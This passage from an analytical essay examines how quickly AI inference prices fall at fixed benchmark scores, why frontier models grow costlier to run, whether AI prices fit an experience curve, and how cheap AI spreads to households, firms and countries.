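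Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. The most important is probably that Cottier and colleagues compared prices per token. Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often cost less per token but write many more tokens. If the token price falls tenfold while the model writes five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves. Gundlach and colleagues also left out the period before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast because the market was new. And they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single cheap release had less effect on the trend.

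Roodman and Emberson also measured the cost of reaching a score instead of the price of a token, so their 13-fold figure is much closer to Gundlach and colleagues' result than to the top of the older range. They covered a longer period and different benchmarks, but both studies found that prices fell faster in mathematics than elsewhere, and faster at high levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest-scoring group.

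A price index gives a much lower number. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one like those that statistical agencies publish for consumer goods, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. By the agencies' usual method for software, which follows the price of the same product over time, AI became only about 10 percent cheaper a year. Developers seldom change a model's price after releasing it, as Gundlach and colleagues also found. The method therefore misses nearly all the savings, which come from switching to a newer model.

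After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, Zhu found that prices fell by about 52 percent a year, or roughly 2-fold, compared with Roodman and Emberson's 13-fold. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that a careful buyer would avoid, while Roodman and Emberson tracked only the cheapest way to reach each score. In Gundlach and colleagues' table, prices also fell more slowly for all models than for the best-value ones, though the gap was smaller. Zhu's index also uses prices per token.

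These differences greatly affect when a capability becomes cheap. Suppose AI can do a job today but costs a hundred times too much. If prices fall 13-fold a year, it will be cheap enough in under two years. At 5-fold a year it would take almost three years, and at Zhu's estimate more than six. The faster rates apply to a buyer who switches to the best-value model whenever a new one comes out. A firm that signs a contract with one supplier and stays with the same model may save almost nothing.

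### The best models cost more to run

The price of a fixed score has been falling, but the cost of getting the best available score has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on their three benchmarks, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If, for example, computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

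An extreme case came at the end of 2024, when OpenAI tested its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, an interview recorded in May 2025, Ord, an Oxford philosopher, said his ten-year-old could solve one of these puzzles in a couple of minutes. He explained that o3 cost so much because it made 1,024 separate attempts at each puzzle, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and then gave its most common answer.

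The 3- to 18-fold range is a rough estimate because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. The researchers had more data on how much of AI's improvement goes with higher spending. They measured how fast scores rose among the best-value models and among models that cost the same to run.

On GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year without this adjustment and by 0.68 with it. At these rates, a buyer whose model scored 50 percent could expect about 79 percent a year later by following the general trend, but only about 66 percent on the same budget. About half of the measured progress on this exam coincided with higher spending. The adjustment made less difference on the other two benchmarks, reducing the yearly gain in logit from 2.6 to 2.2 for AIME and from 1.1 to 0.9 for SWE-bench Verified.

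This correlation does not prove that spending caused the improvement. Adjusting for cost made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but seven models are too few for a firm conclusion.

The rising cost also makes the trend harder to study. Some models now cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, more than many university groups can afford. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* notes that reasoning models do better the more a tester spends on running them, so finding out what they can do is expensive.

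### Is the higher cost here to stay?

Ord argues that running costs are rising because of how developers now improve their models. Until about 2024, they mostly made models bigger and spent longer on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. That is expensive, but the developer pays for it only once. If a training run costs $100 million and customers use the model a billion times, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each use, and this amount falls as people use the model more.

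Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether it got them right. Ord thinks this helps mainly because it teaches the model to use a longer chain of reasoning well. The model has to write out that reasoning every time someone uses it, so the cost per use does not shrink as the number of users grows.

Developers could try to avoid this by doing more reinforcement learning and keeping the reasoning short, but Ord argues that this would take a much larger increase in computation. He relies on two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Scaling up computation during use by a factor of 100 raised the score on AIME from about 20 to about 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to about 66 percent, roughly half as steep a rise. At that rate, developers would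 need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more computation during use.

Ord could already see the effect on customers by May 2025. For a while, anyone could use the best AI system in the world for $20 a month. OpenAI then introduced a subscription that cost ten times as much, and Ord expected such price differences to grow.

In February 2026, Denain agreed with Ord about the longer outputs but argued that the expense is temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Suppose the first AI able to build a perfect copy of the web interface for a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

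Denain was also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts contained only a few data points, and the company had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. Better training methods can also change the result considerably. In one comparison he cites, a newer reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as much as an older one for the same increase in computation, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

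Gundlach and colleagues found that higher spending mattered least on two benchmarks, AIME and SWE-bench Verified. The researchers suggest this may be because reinforcement learning improved performance there without directly raising the cost of use. This gives Denain some further support, because if Ord were right about the main effect of reinforcement learning, spending should matter most on this kind of problem.

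Denain's case is strong for capabilities that already exist, but weaker for how soon the newest ones will become cheap, because the starting price may be rising. Suppose the best AI costs ten times more to run each year, and the price of each capability falls tenfold a year after it first appears. A capability that first appears in 2026 at $100 a task would cost $1 in 2028. One that first appears in 2027 would start at $1,000 and not reach $1 until 2030. Cheap AI would improve half as fast as the best AI, so the gap between them would widen every year.

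That calculation leaves out the value of the work. An AI that does a week's work for $1,000 is a better bargain than one that does an hour's work for $100. Employers care whether the cost of using AI rises faster than the amount of human work it replaces.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) compares the hourly cost of AI agents with that of a human software engineer, about $120. It uses a chart from METR, an organisation that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The chart shows how a model's time horizon grows with spending per task. Ord divides that spending by the time horizon to get the hourly cost.

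At their cheapest, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). They became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and concluded that practical use of AI will fall further and further behind what METR's tests show to be possible.

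These rates are probably too high. A model's measured time horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks, so the budget for each task has to be large enough to cover those. Ord divides that budget by the shorter time horizon, which exaggerates the cost of an hour's work. He also notes that the chart covered only a few models and used estimated prices for the newer OpenAI models, based on the expensive o1. His evidence shows that a model's last gains in ability can cost many times more than its earlier ones, but it is too weak to establish that hourly costs are rising from one generation to the next.

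### What benchmark prices leave out

All of these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. That may not be true if developers train a model to do well on a benchmark, or if the test questions end up in the training data (contamination). A small, cheap model could then match a large one on the benchmark but do much worse at real work. Denain thinks this may explain part of the measured fall in prices, since distilled models do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below some minimum size probably also can't be good general agents, however well they are trained, in which case the decline in prices would slow for that kind of work.

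Zhu tested how much contamination matters by leaving out the benchmarks that showed signs of it. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the yearly rate of price decline changed by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, which is large compared with the overall estimate of 0.73. This can happen because a price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. If a new model costs the same as an old one, it ranks higher whether it is slightly better or far better, but the quality-adjusted price falls much more if it is far better.

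Customers may also pay less than the service costs to provide. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have lost large amounts of investors' money, so part of the fall in prices may come from a growing subsidy. A constant subsidy would make AI look cheaper than it is but would not affect the trend.

A big swing from profit to subsidy could account for a good part of the decline, but most of it would still come from lower costs. Suppose a developer charged twice what it cost to run a model, and two years later charges half the cost. This change alone would lower the price fourfold. At 13-fold a year, the price falls 169-fold in two years, so the underlying cost would have fallen about 42-fold, or 6.5-fold a year. The open-weight results also suggest that costs have fallen, since a company that only hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell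 at a loss for years. Prices could still rise if investors stopped accepting losses. Gundlach and colleagues also saw prices rise for some older models when the cheapest providers stopped offering them, but left these increases out of their analysis.

Listed prices can mislead buyers even when they cover the seller's costs. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. In 32 percent of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more to use. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80 percent below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38 percent more across all the tasks because it used more tokens. When the same model answered the same question several times, the length of its reasoning varied by up to 9.7-fold, so a firm that budgets from an average cost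 may get some very large bills.

The biggest omission is the cost of failed attempts and of the people who check the results. Mira, another reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that a benchmark measures the price of thinking, whereas a business also pays for retries, checking software and the person who approves the work. Mira expected the full cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Zhu's results are consistent with this. He found no clear decline in the price per completed task, because reasoning models used more tokens, which cancelled out the fall in the price of each token.

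A simple formula shows how much checking matters. If each attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *h*, and a proportion *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of one good result is

(*a* + *h*) / *p*

Suppose AI attempts a bookkeeping task for $1 and gets it right half the time. A bookkeeper on $20 an hour spends six minutes checking each attempt, which costs $2. A correct result then costs $6 on average. If the price of AI falls 13-fold, an attempt costs about 8 cents, but a correct result still costs $4.15. Another 13-fold fall would save only 14 cents more, because the bookkeeper's time accounts for $4 of the cost of each correct result.

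Better reliability would save more than lower prices would. If the AI still cost $1 but succeeded nine times in ten, a correct result would cost $3.33. The bookkeeper would save even more by trusting the AI enough to check only one entry in ten.

The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the bookkeeper catches every mistake and that a failed task is as likely as any other to succeed on the next attempt. In Benchek and colleagues' tests of month-end accounting, every model failed most of the tasks on all eight tries, and a lower price per attempt doesn't help with tasks like those.

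## Do AI prices follow an experience curve?

Wide use helps make AI cheaper if its price falls with cumulative production, as in Wright's law, but not if it falls with time alone, as in Moore's law. To fit an experience curve, a forecaster needs the price per unit and the total number of units produced. Wright could count aircraft, but for AI the unit could be a token, a completed task or an amount of computation, and the learning rate depends heavily on the choice.

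### Three ways to count

The price of a token, the unit developers bill by, has hardly changed. In Zhu's data, the listed price of a given model fell by about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the average listed price of the benchmarked models on sale rose by about 7 percent a year. By that average, AI's learning rate is slightly below zero. Customers were getting much better models for roughly the same price per token.

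Zhu finds that prices fell about 40 percent a year after adjusting for quality. (His higher figure of 52 percent includes August 2026, when the source of his price data changed.) Meanwhile, Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an investor's article, reports that paid traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, rose from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens a week in six months. At that pace, traffic would grow 25-fold in a year, or 4.6 doublings, and a 40 percent price fall would imply a learning rate of only 10 percent. But OpenRouter's traffic may be growing faster than AI use as a whole.

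A completed task is closer to what customers want to buy, but there seems to be no public count of the tasks AI has completed. The price per task is also uncertain, and Zhu's estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall. He had only one measurement, from the summer of 2026, of how many tokens each model uses per task, and he had to assume that the number had never changed.

Computation is easier to count, because researchers can estimate it from chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds, the cumulative total will soon grow at the same rate, or about 1.3 doublings a year. But the growth rate depends on how computing power is measured. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents,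 a measure that also accounts for chips' memory and the connections between them, grew 4.6-fold.

If the price falls by a factor of *P* in a year while cumulative production doubles *D* times, the learning rate is 1 − *P*^(−1/*D*). The table shows this rate for the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score and for the 3-fold part of the price decline that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

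| What the forecaster counts | Yearly growth | Learning rate, 13-fold fall | Learning rate, 3-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold | 2.5-fold | 86% | 56% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | 69% | 39% |
| Tokens sold through OpenRouter | 25-fold | 42% | 21% |

Most published learning rates for other technologies lie between 5 and 40 percent. Compared with that range, the same AI price history can look extraordinary or only slightly unusual, depending on what the forecaster counts as production.

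These calculations all mix units, since they compare the price of a result with an amount of computation or text. A consistent calculation would compare the price of a result with the number of results produced. Suppose hardware accounts for 1.4-fold of the 13-fold fall and better software for the remaining 9.3-fold. The same chips could then produce 9.3 times as many answers of a given quality each year. If computing power also grew 2.5-fold, the number of answers could grow about 23-fold, which gives a learning rate of 43 percent.

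That figure is close to the usual range, but it isn't evidence that AI companies learn from producing answers. A better algorithm lowers the price of an answer by the same factor as it raises the number of answers a chip can produce. If the world's chips never changed and only software improved, the price would halve with every doubling of output, giving a learning rate of 50 percent regardless of what caused the improvement.

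### Ordinary chips, unusual software

Computing power is the best unit for judging the hardware part of the decline, because both price and production can be measured in terms of it. If the same money bought 1.3 times as much computing power each year, the learning rate would be about 18 percent. It would be 22 percent with the 1.4-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed, and 26 percent with the 1.49-fold yearly gain that Epoch AI now estimates since 2023.

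All three rates are typical of manufactured goods. The gains were uneven. Computing power per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Experience making AI chips probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because their makers also benefit from progress in the rest of the semiconductor industry.

The software part does not look like an ordinary manufactured good. Measured against computing power, the 3-fold algorithmic gain implies a learning rate of 56 percent, and the whole 13-fold fall implies 86 percent. At 86 percent, every doubling of computing power sold would cut the price of an answer to a seventh. Isopropyl alcohol also had an implausibly high rate, partly because something other than production was lowering its cost, and the same is probably true of AI.

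Growth in chip sales has slowed enough to allow a rough test of the experience curve. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about 6-fold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since then. If the learning rate were a constant 86 percent, prices should have fallen around 150-fold in 2023. But Roodman and Bye found that prices had fallen roughly 13-fold a year since late 2021. This favours a steady decline over time rather than an experience curve, but the test is weak because the early price data are coarse and cumulative sales respond slowly to a jump in quarterly sales. Gundlach and colleagues also suspect that prices fell unusually fast in the market's first years.

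The price data do resemble an experience curve in that the price of a newly reached score falls fastest at first. This would happen if production were counted from zero for each level of performance, because the first doublings would come quickly and later ones would take longer. But prices would follow the same path if sellers charged a premium at first and competition then reduced it. Telling the two explanations apart would require production figures for each level of performance.

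### Attempts to fit a curve to AI

The main studies of AI prices track how they change over time. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), for example, finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Those declines would imply learning rates of about 38 and 29 percent, respectively, when compared with the growth in computing power sold. These rates are ordinary, but they don't account for most of the improvement in what a token can do.

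Comparisons between AI and Wright's aircraft usually concern training. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that an engineer planning a new language model uses Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft". The tokens here are the text the model learns from, and what falls is the model's error, not its price. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual formula:

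*L* = *E* + *B* × *C*^(−*κ*)

*L* measures how badly the model predicts text, *C* is the computation used in training, and *E* is a floor that no amount of computation can get below. *B* and *κ* are constants. The formula has the same shape as Wright's law with a cost floor added. Lu uses a *κ* of 0.063 as an example. At that value, doubling the computation removes only about 4 percent of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 60,000 times as much computation.

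Lu concludes that developers can keep improving their models only if they repeatedly double the efficiency of their chips and software. He compares this with Moore's law, which he sees more as an expectation the chip industry organised itself around than as a law of nature. He finds no single pace of improvement for AI. The computation needed to match an early image-recognition system halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test halved about every three months between late 2022 and late 2024.

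If Lu is right, much of the fall in price is a by-product of the effort to build better models. Some experimental evidence suggests that progress in algorithms depends on the scale of that effort. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the standard estimate, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. Extrapolating from its results gives a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but according to the paper, such extrapolation neglects how the benefit of an invention depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

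They first removed modern features from a small language model, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same quality. Most features saved less than half of the computation. Together, all the changes since the older design made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7 times. Adding other inventions from the literature still left the total below 100 times, far short of 22,000 times.

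The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. Transformers are the design behind nearly all current language models, and LSTMs are a common earlier design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as developers use more computation.

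An extrapolation to 2023 budgets could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms, and both yield larger gains at larger scales.

The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the period. Progress in algorithms may therefore have come mostly from a few inventions that became more useful as computation grew, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. In that case, progress would slow if developers stopped increasing training computation, no matter how many answers they sold.

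This evidence has two large gaps. The experimental models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating to far larger models. The study also measures the cost of training, while customers pay for inference. A design that learns more efficiently can often reach the same quality with a smaller model, which makes inference cheaper too, but the savings need not be equal.

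### What makes the software cheaper

AI mostly gets cheaper when new models arrive, whereas Wright's aircraft got cheaper while the design stayed the same. Zhu found that half of the total decline in his main index came in two months, February and September 2025. In each of the three months with the largest falls, the decline came almost entirely from new models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. An existing model may still become cheaper to run as it produces more answers, but if so, developers seldom pass the saving on to customers.

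The prices of new AI models fall for several independent reasons. The venture-capital firm a16z argued in 2024 that this makes the future of the price trend "very hard to predict", whereas computer makers could rely on one underlying trend in transistors.

Research spending is probably one of the most important factors. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate research spending, but they show how quickly the resources available for research have grown. This growth has to slow at some point, because another five years of 4-fold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to about $40 trillion, more than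 the United States produces in a year.

Using AI lowers its price indirectly if customers' money pays for this research. Wing VC puts OpenAI's revenue at $3.7 billion in 2024 and its reported annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026. But investors also pay for much of the research, so research spending can rise before sales do, or collapse while people still use AI heavily.

Distilling large models into small ones is a second source of savings. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why prices fall fastest for the highest scores. The new models in Zhu's data fit this explanation. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 43 percent of the September fall, and GPT-4.1 nano for 66 percent of the May fall. Both are small models that OpenAI sold alongside much larger ones, but it's impossible to tell from prices whether OpenAI distilled them.

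Competition also lowers prices, but sellers can cut their profit margins only so far. A company that reduces its margin from 50 to 10 percent of the price can charge 44 percent less, but then has little margin left to cut. Gundlach and colleagues found a possible example of such a cut. The price of models scoring 40 to 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam, dropped suddenly, while the price of open-weight models with similar scores did not.

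Finally, serving more customers at once makes each answer cheaper. A chip can process many requests together, which is called batching, instead of loading the model's parameters separately for each one. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that some of these methods are worthwhile only above a certain volume of work. This is the most direct way that use lowers prices. However, the saving depends on how many customers a company has now, not on how many answers it has ever produced, so it would disappear if the customers left.

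Most of these causes depend on developers continuing to build better models. A small model can't learn an ability from a large one until someone has built a large model with that ability. Competitors can keep reducing the premium on new capabilities only if new capabilities keep appearing. If developers stopped building larger models, they could still distil the existing ones and improve the software that runs them, so prices would probably keep falling for a while. Nobody knows how long that would last, because all the price data come from years when the best models were improving rapidly.

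A capability that costs a hundred times too much would become affordable in under two years if its price fell 13-fold a year. If software stopped improving and only chips got cheaper, at 1.49-fold a year, it would take more than eleven years.

### How wrong could a three-year forecast be?

Farmer and Lafond's error formula shows how far a price forecast could miss even if the average trend never changes. Suppose a forecaster has three yearly price changes, projects them three years ahead, and assumes a typical yearly shock of 0.5 in the logarithm of the price:

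variance = 0.5² × (3 + 3²/3) = 1.5

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1.22, which corresponds to a factor of 3.4 in the price. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost about 5 cents in three years, with a two-in-three chance of costing between 1.3 and 15 cents. That range is wide, but at this rate prices fall by a factor of 3.4 in about half a year. At 5-fold a year, the same fall would take about nine months.

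The shock of 0.5 is an assumption, because three years of data are too few to measure it well. It isn't obviously too large, since the logarithm of Zhu's quality-adjusted price fell by 0.81 over the last eleven months of 2025 but didn't clearly fall in the first seven months of 2026.

A shock of 0.5 may well be too small. For the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, the typical shock was about three quarters of the yearly decline, which for AI would be 1.9. The price forecast could then easily be wrong by a factor of about 110, or almost two years of progress. Their tests also suggested doubling the variance to allow for runs of good and bad years. Even with a shock of 0.5, that raises the factor to 5.7 and the delay to eight months.

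A change in the trend could cause a much larger error. The formula allows for error in the estimated average decline but assumes that the true average stays the same. Suppose the price falls 13-fold next year, then developers stop improving their software and only the 1.49-fold yearly hardware gain continues. After three years the $100 task would cost about $3.50 instead of 5 cents, or about 76 times the forecast. With a shock of 0.5, the formula puts the chance of so large an error below one in a thousand. A forecaster of coal-fired electricity in 1970 would have made the same kind of mistake despite having a far longer record.

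A chip shortage could also break the trend, sooner for some kinds of AI than for others. Epoch AI expects that if demand keeps growing as it has, computing power will soon run short, especially for agents that keep a lot of text in memory. Customers who need the most capable models would then pay more, while everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper models, which are also improving, so they might not lose any capability. A price forecast based on exam questions could then remain accurate even as long agent tasks became more expensive.

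Prices may also fall faster than they have so far if AI systems take over more of the research that makes software efficient. Forecasts based on the past few years would then give too late a date for cheap AI.

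## Does cheap AI become widely used AI?

Even an accurate price forecast gives only the date when AI becomes affordable for a job. Before people outside the company that built the AI can rely on it, they must also get access to it and change how they work. With AI, the wait for access has been months, and the wait for an affordable price has often been a few years. Earlier technologies commonly took decades to go from affordable to routine.

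### From one company's model to anyone's

A developer can restrict a closed model, raise its price or withdraw it, but nobody can do this to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a good measure of how long a few companies control a new capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of overall capability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot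 released its weights on 4 November.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so open-weight developers have roughly kept pace without catching up. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer lag is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

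The lag also depends on the skill. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

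All of these lags are measured from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full delay from when a capability first exists to when anyone can download it is longer by an unknown amount.

People who can download a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Ergo has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while the largest graphics cards sold for home computers hold about 32. In practice, a company with a room full of servers has to host a model that large and sell access to it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. The measures, listed in *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, were mostly exam questions and users' votes on which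 of two answers they preferred. An agent working through a long task has to keep much more text in memory than a chatbot answering one question, so models run on home computers may be further behind on that kind of work.

The newest open models are not especially cheap either. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). That saving is small compared with the yearly drop in the price of a given level of performance, which is about 13-fold. The big savings come later, when much smaller models can do the same job.

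Many buyers still pay for the best closed models because these keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2. A cheaper model from last year may be enough for a bookkeeper's routine entries, though it is unclear whether the bookkeeper's firm will reorganise its accounts around it.

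### What held up the electric factory

The economic historian Paul David examined a similar delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. They provided slightly more than half by the early 1920s, and electrification did not noticeably raise productivity until then.

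In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran under the ceilings, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and put each machine where a belt could connect it to a shaft, even if materials then had to travel back and forth. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used one to replace the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little.

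The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order the work required, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant abandoning buildings that still worked, and engineers and architects needed time to learn how to design the new ones. Most owners waited until they needed a new factory for other reasons.

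Part of the delay in adopting electricity came from its price. That price halved only about every 15 years, while the price of AI at a given level of performance halves about every three months, so this part of the delay should be far shorter for AI. Falling prices do much less to shorten the time needed to redesign work.

In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and sooner if the technology was newer. "Adopted" here means that a country had started using the technology, not that most people there had it. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, but falling further behind in how heavily they use it.

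AI is an extreme case of the first half of that pattern, since a new model can reach most countries on the day of its release. We can therefore learn very little about AI's diffusion from arrival dates, and how intensively countries use it matters much more.

### Trying AI and relying on it

Surveys of American adults give very different figures for AI use depending on the question. The Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months and what for (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI*, 2026). The Pew Research Center's figure is for chatbot use (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, 2026). Rainie and Anderson (*Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026) asked about use of a language model in the past week, and Edelman (*Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*) reports how many people use AI at least six days a week.

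| What people reported | Share | Date | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a language model in the past week | 65% | May 2026 | 52% in early 2025 | Rainie and Anderson |
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% | June 2025 | – | USAFacts |
| Use chatbots | 49% | published June 2026 | 33% two years before | TechSpot |
| Household used AI as an assistant for work | 21% | June 2025 | – | USAFacts |
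| Use AI at least six days a week | 19% | August 2026 | 8% in March 2026 | Edelman |
| Household used AI instead of hiring someone | 4.5% | June 2025 | – | USAFacts |

The share of people who used a language model in one week can't really be higher than the share who use chatbots at all, so the surveys must differ in their wording or in whom they reached. Changes within one survey are more informative than comparisons between surveys. Within individual surveys, use is growing quickly, and frequent use is growing fastest.

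The last row of the table comes closest to measuring reliance. In mid-2025, more than half of households had someone who used AI, but fewer than one in twenty had used it instead of paying a person. The figure has probably risen since.

Firms were further behind. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of American businesses, 3.7 percent reported using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and just under 10 percent did in August 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked a broader question and found that 20 percent of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent the year before. National figures ranged from 42 percent in Denmark to about 5 percent in Romania, although firms in both countries could buy the same models at the same prices. Microsoft estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second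 half of 2025, and that the share was much higher in rich countries than in poor ones.

Spending is another sign of reliance, because people seldom keep paying for something they only wanted to try. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives annualized revenues of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, with six leading Chinese developers together earning about a tenth as much. The total is only about a thousandth of world output, but revenue understates how much work AI does, since cheap models bring in little revenue per task and many people use free ones.

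### Do organisations set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the diffusion of those products. Methods can improve within months. Product developers then have to make a model reliable enough for a particular job, and the people who do that job have to learn what to trust it with. Organisations may also have to change their procedures, and governments their laws. The pace of these last changes depends on people and institutions, and better models do not speed it up.

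Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption where mistakes do the most harm. One example is a tool that the medical-software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it on real patients, it missed two thirds of the cases. Hospitals with this experience would reasonably want long trials before using the next tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that most use was light. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

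The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, took the opposite view in December 2025. He called slow diffusion an excuse for models that were not yet good enough. He argued that an AI that could do an employee's job would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, because it could read all of the firm's files and messages within minutes. Such an AI could also do part of the adaptation itself, which electric motors could not do for the factory owners who spent decades adapting to them. It could write the software that connects it to the firm's accounts, move old records into a new format, draft the new procedures and answer the staff's questions about them.

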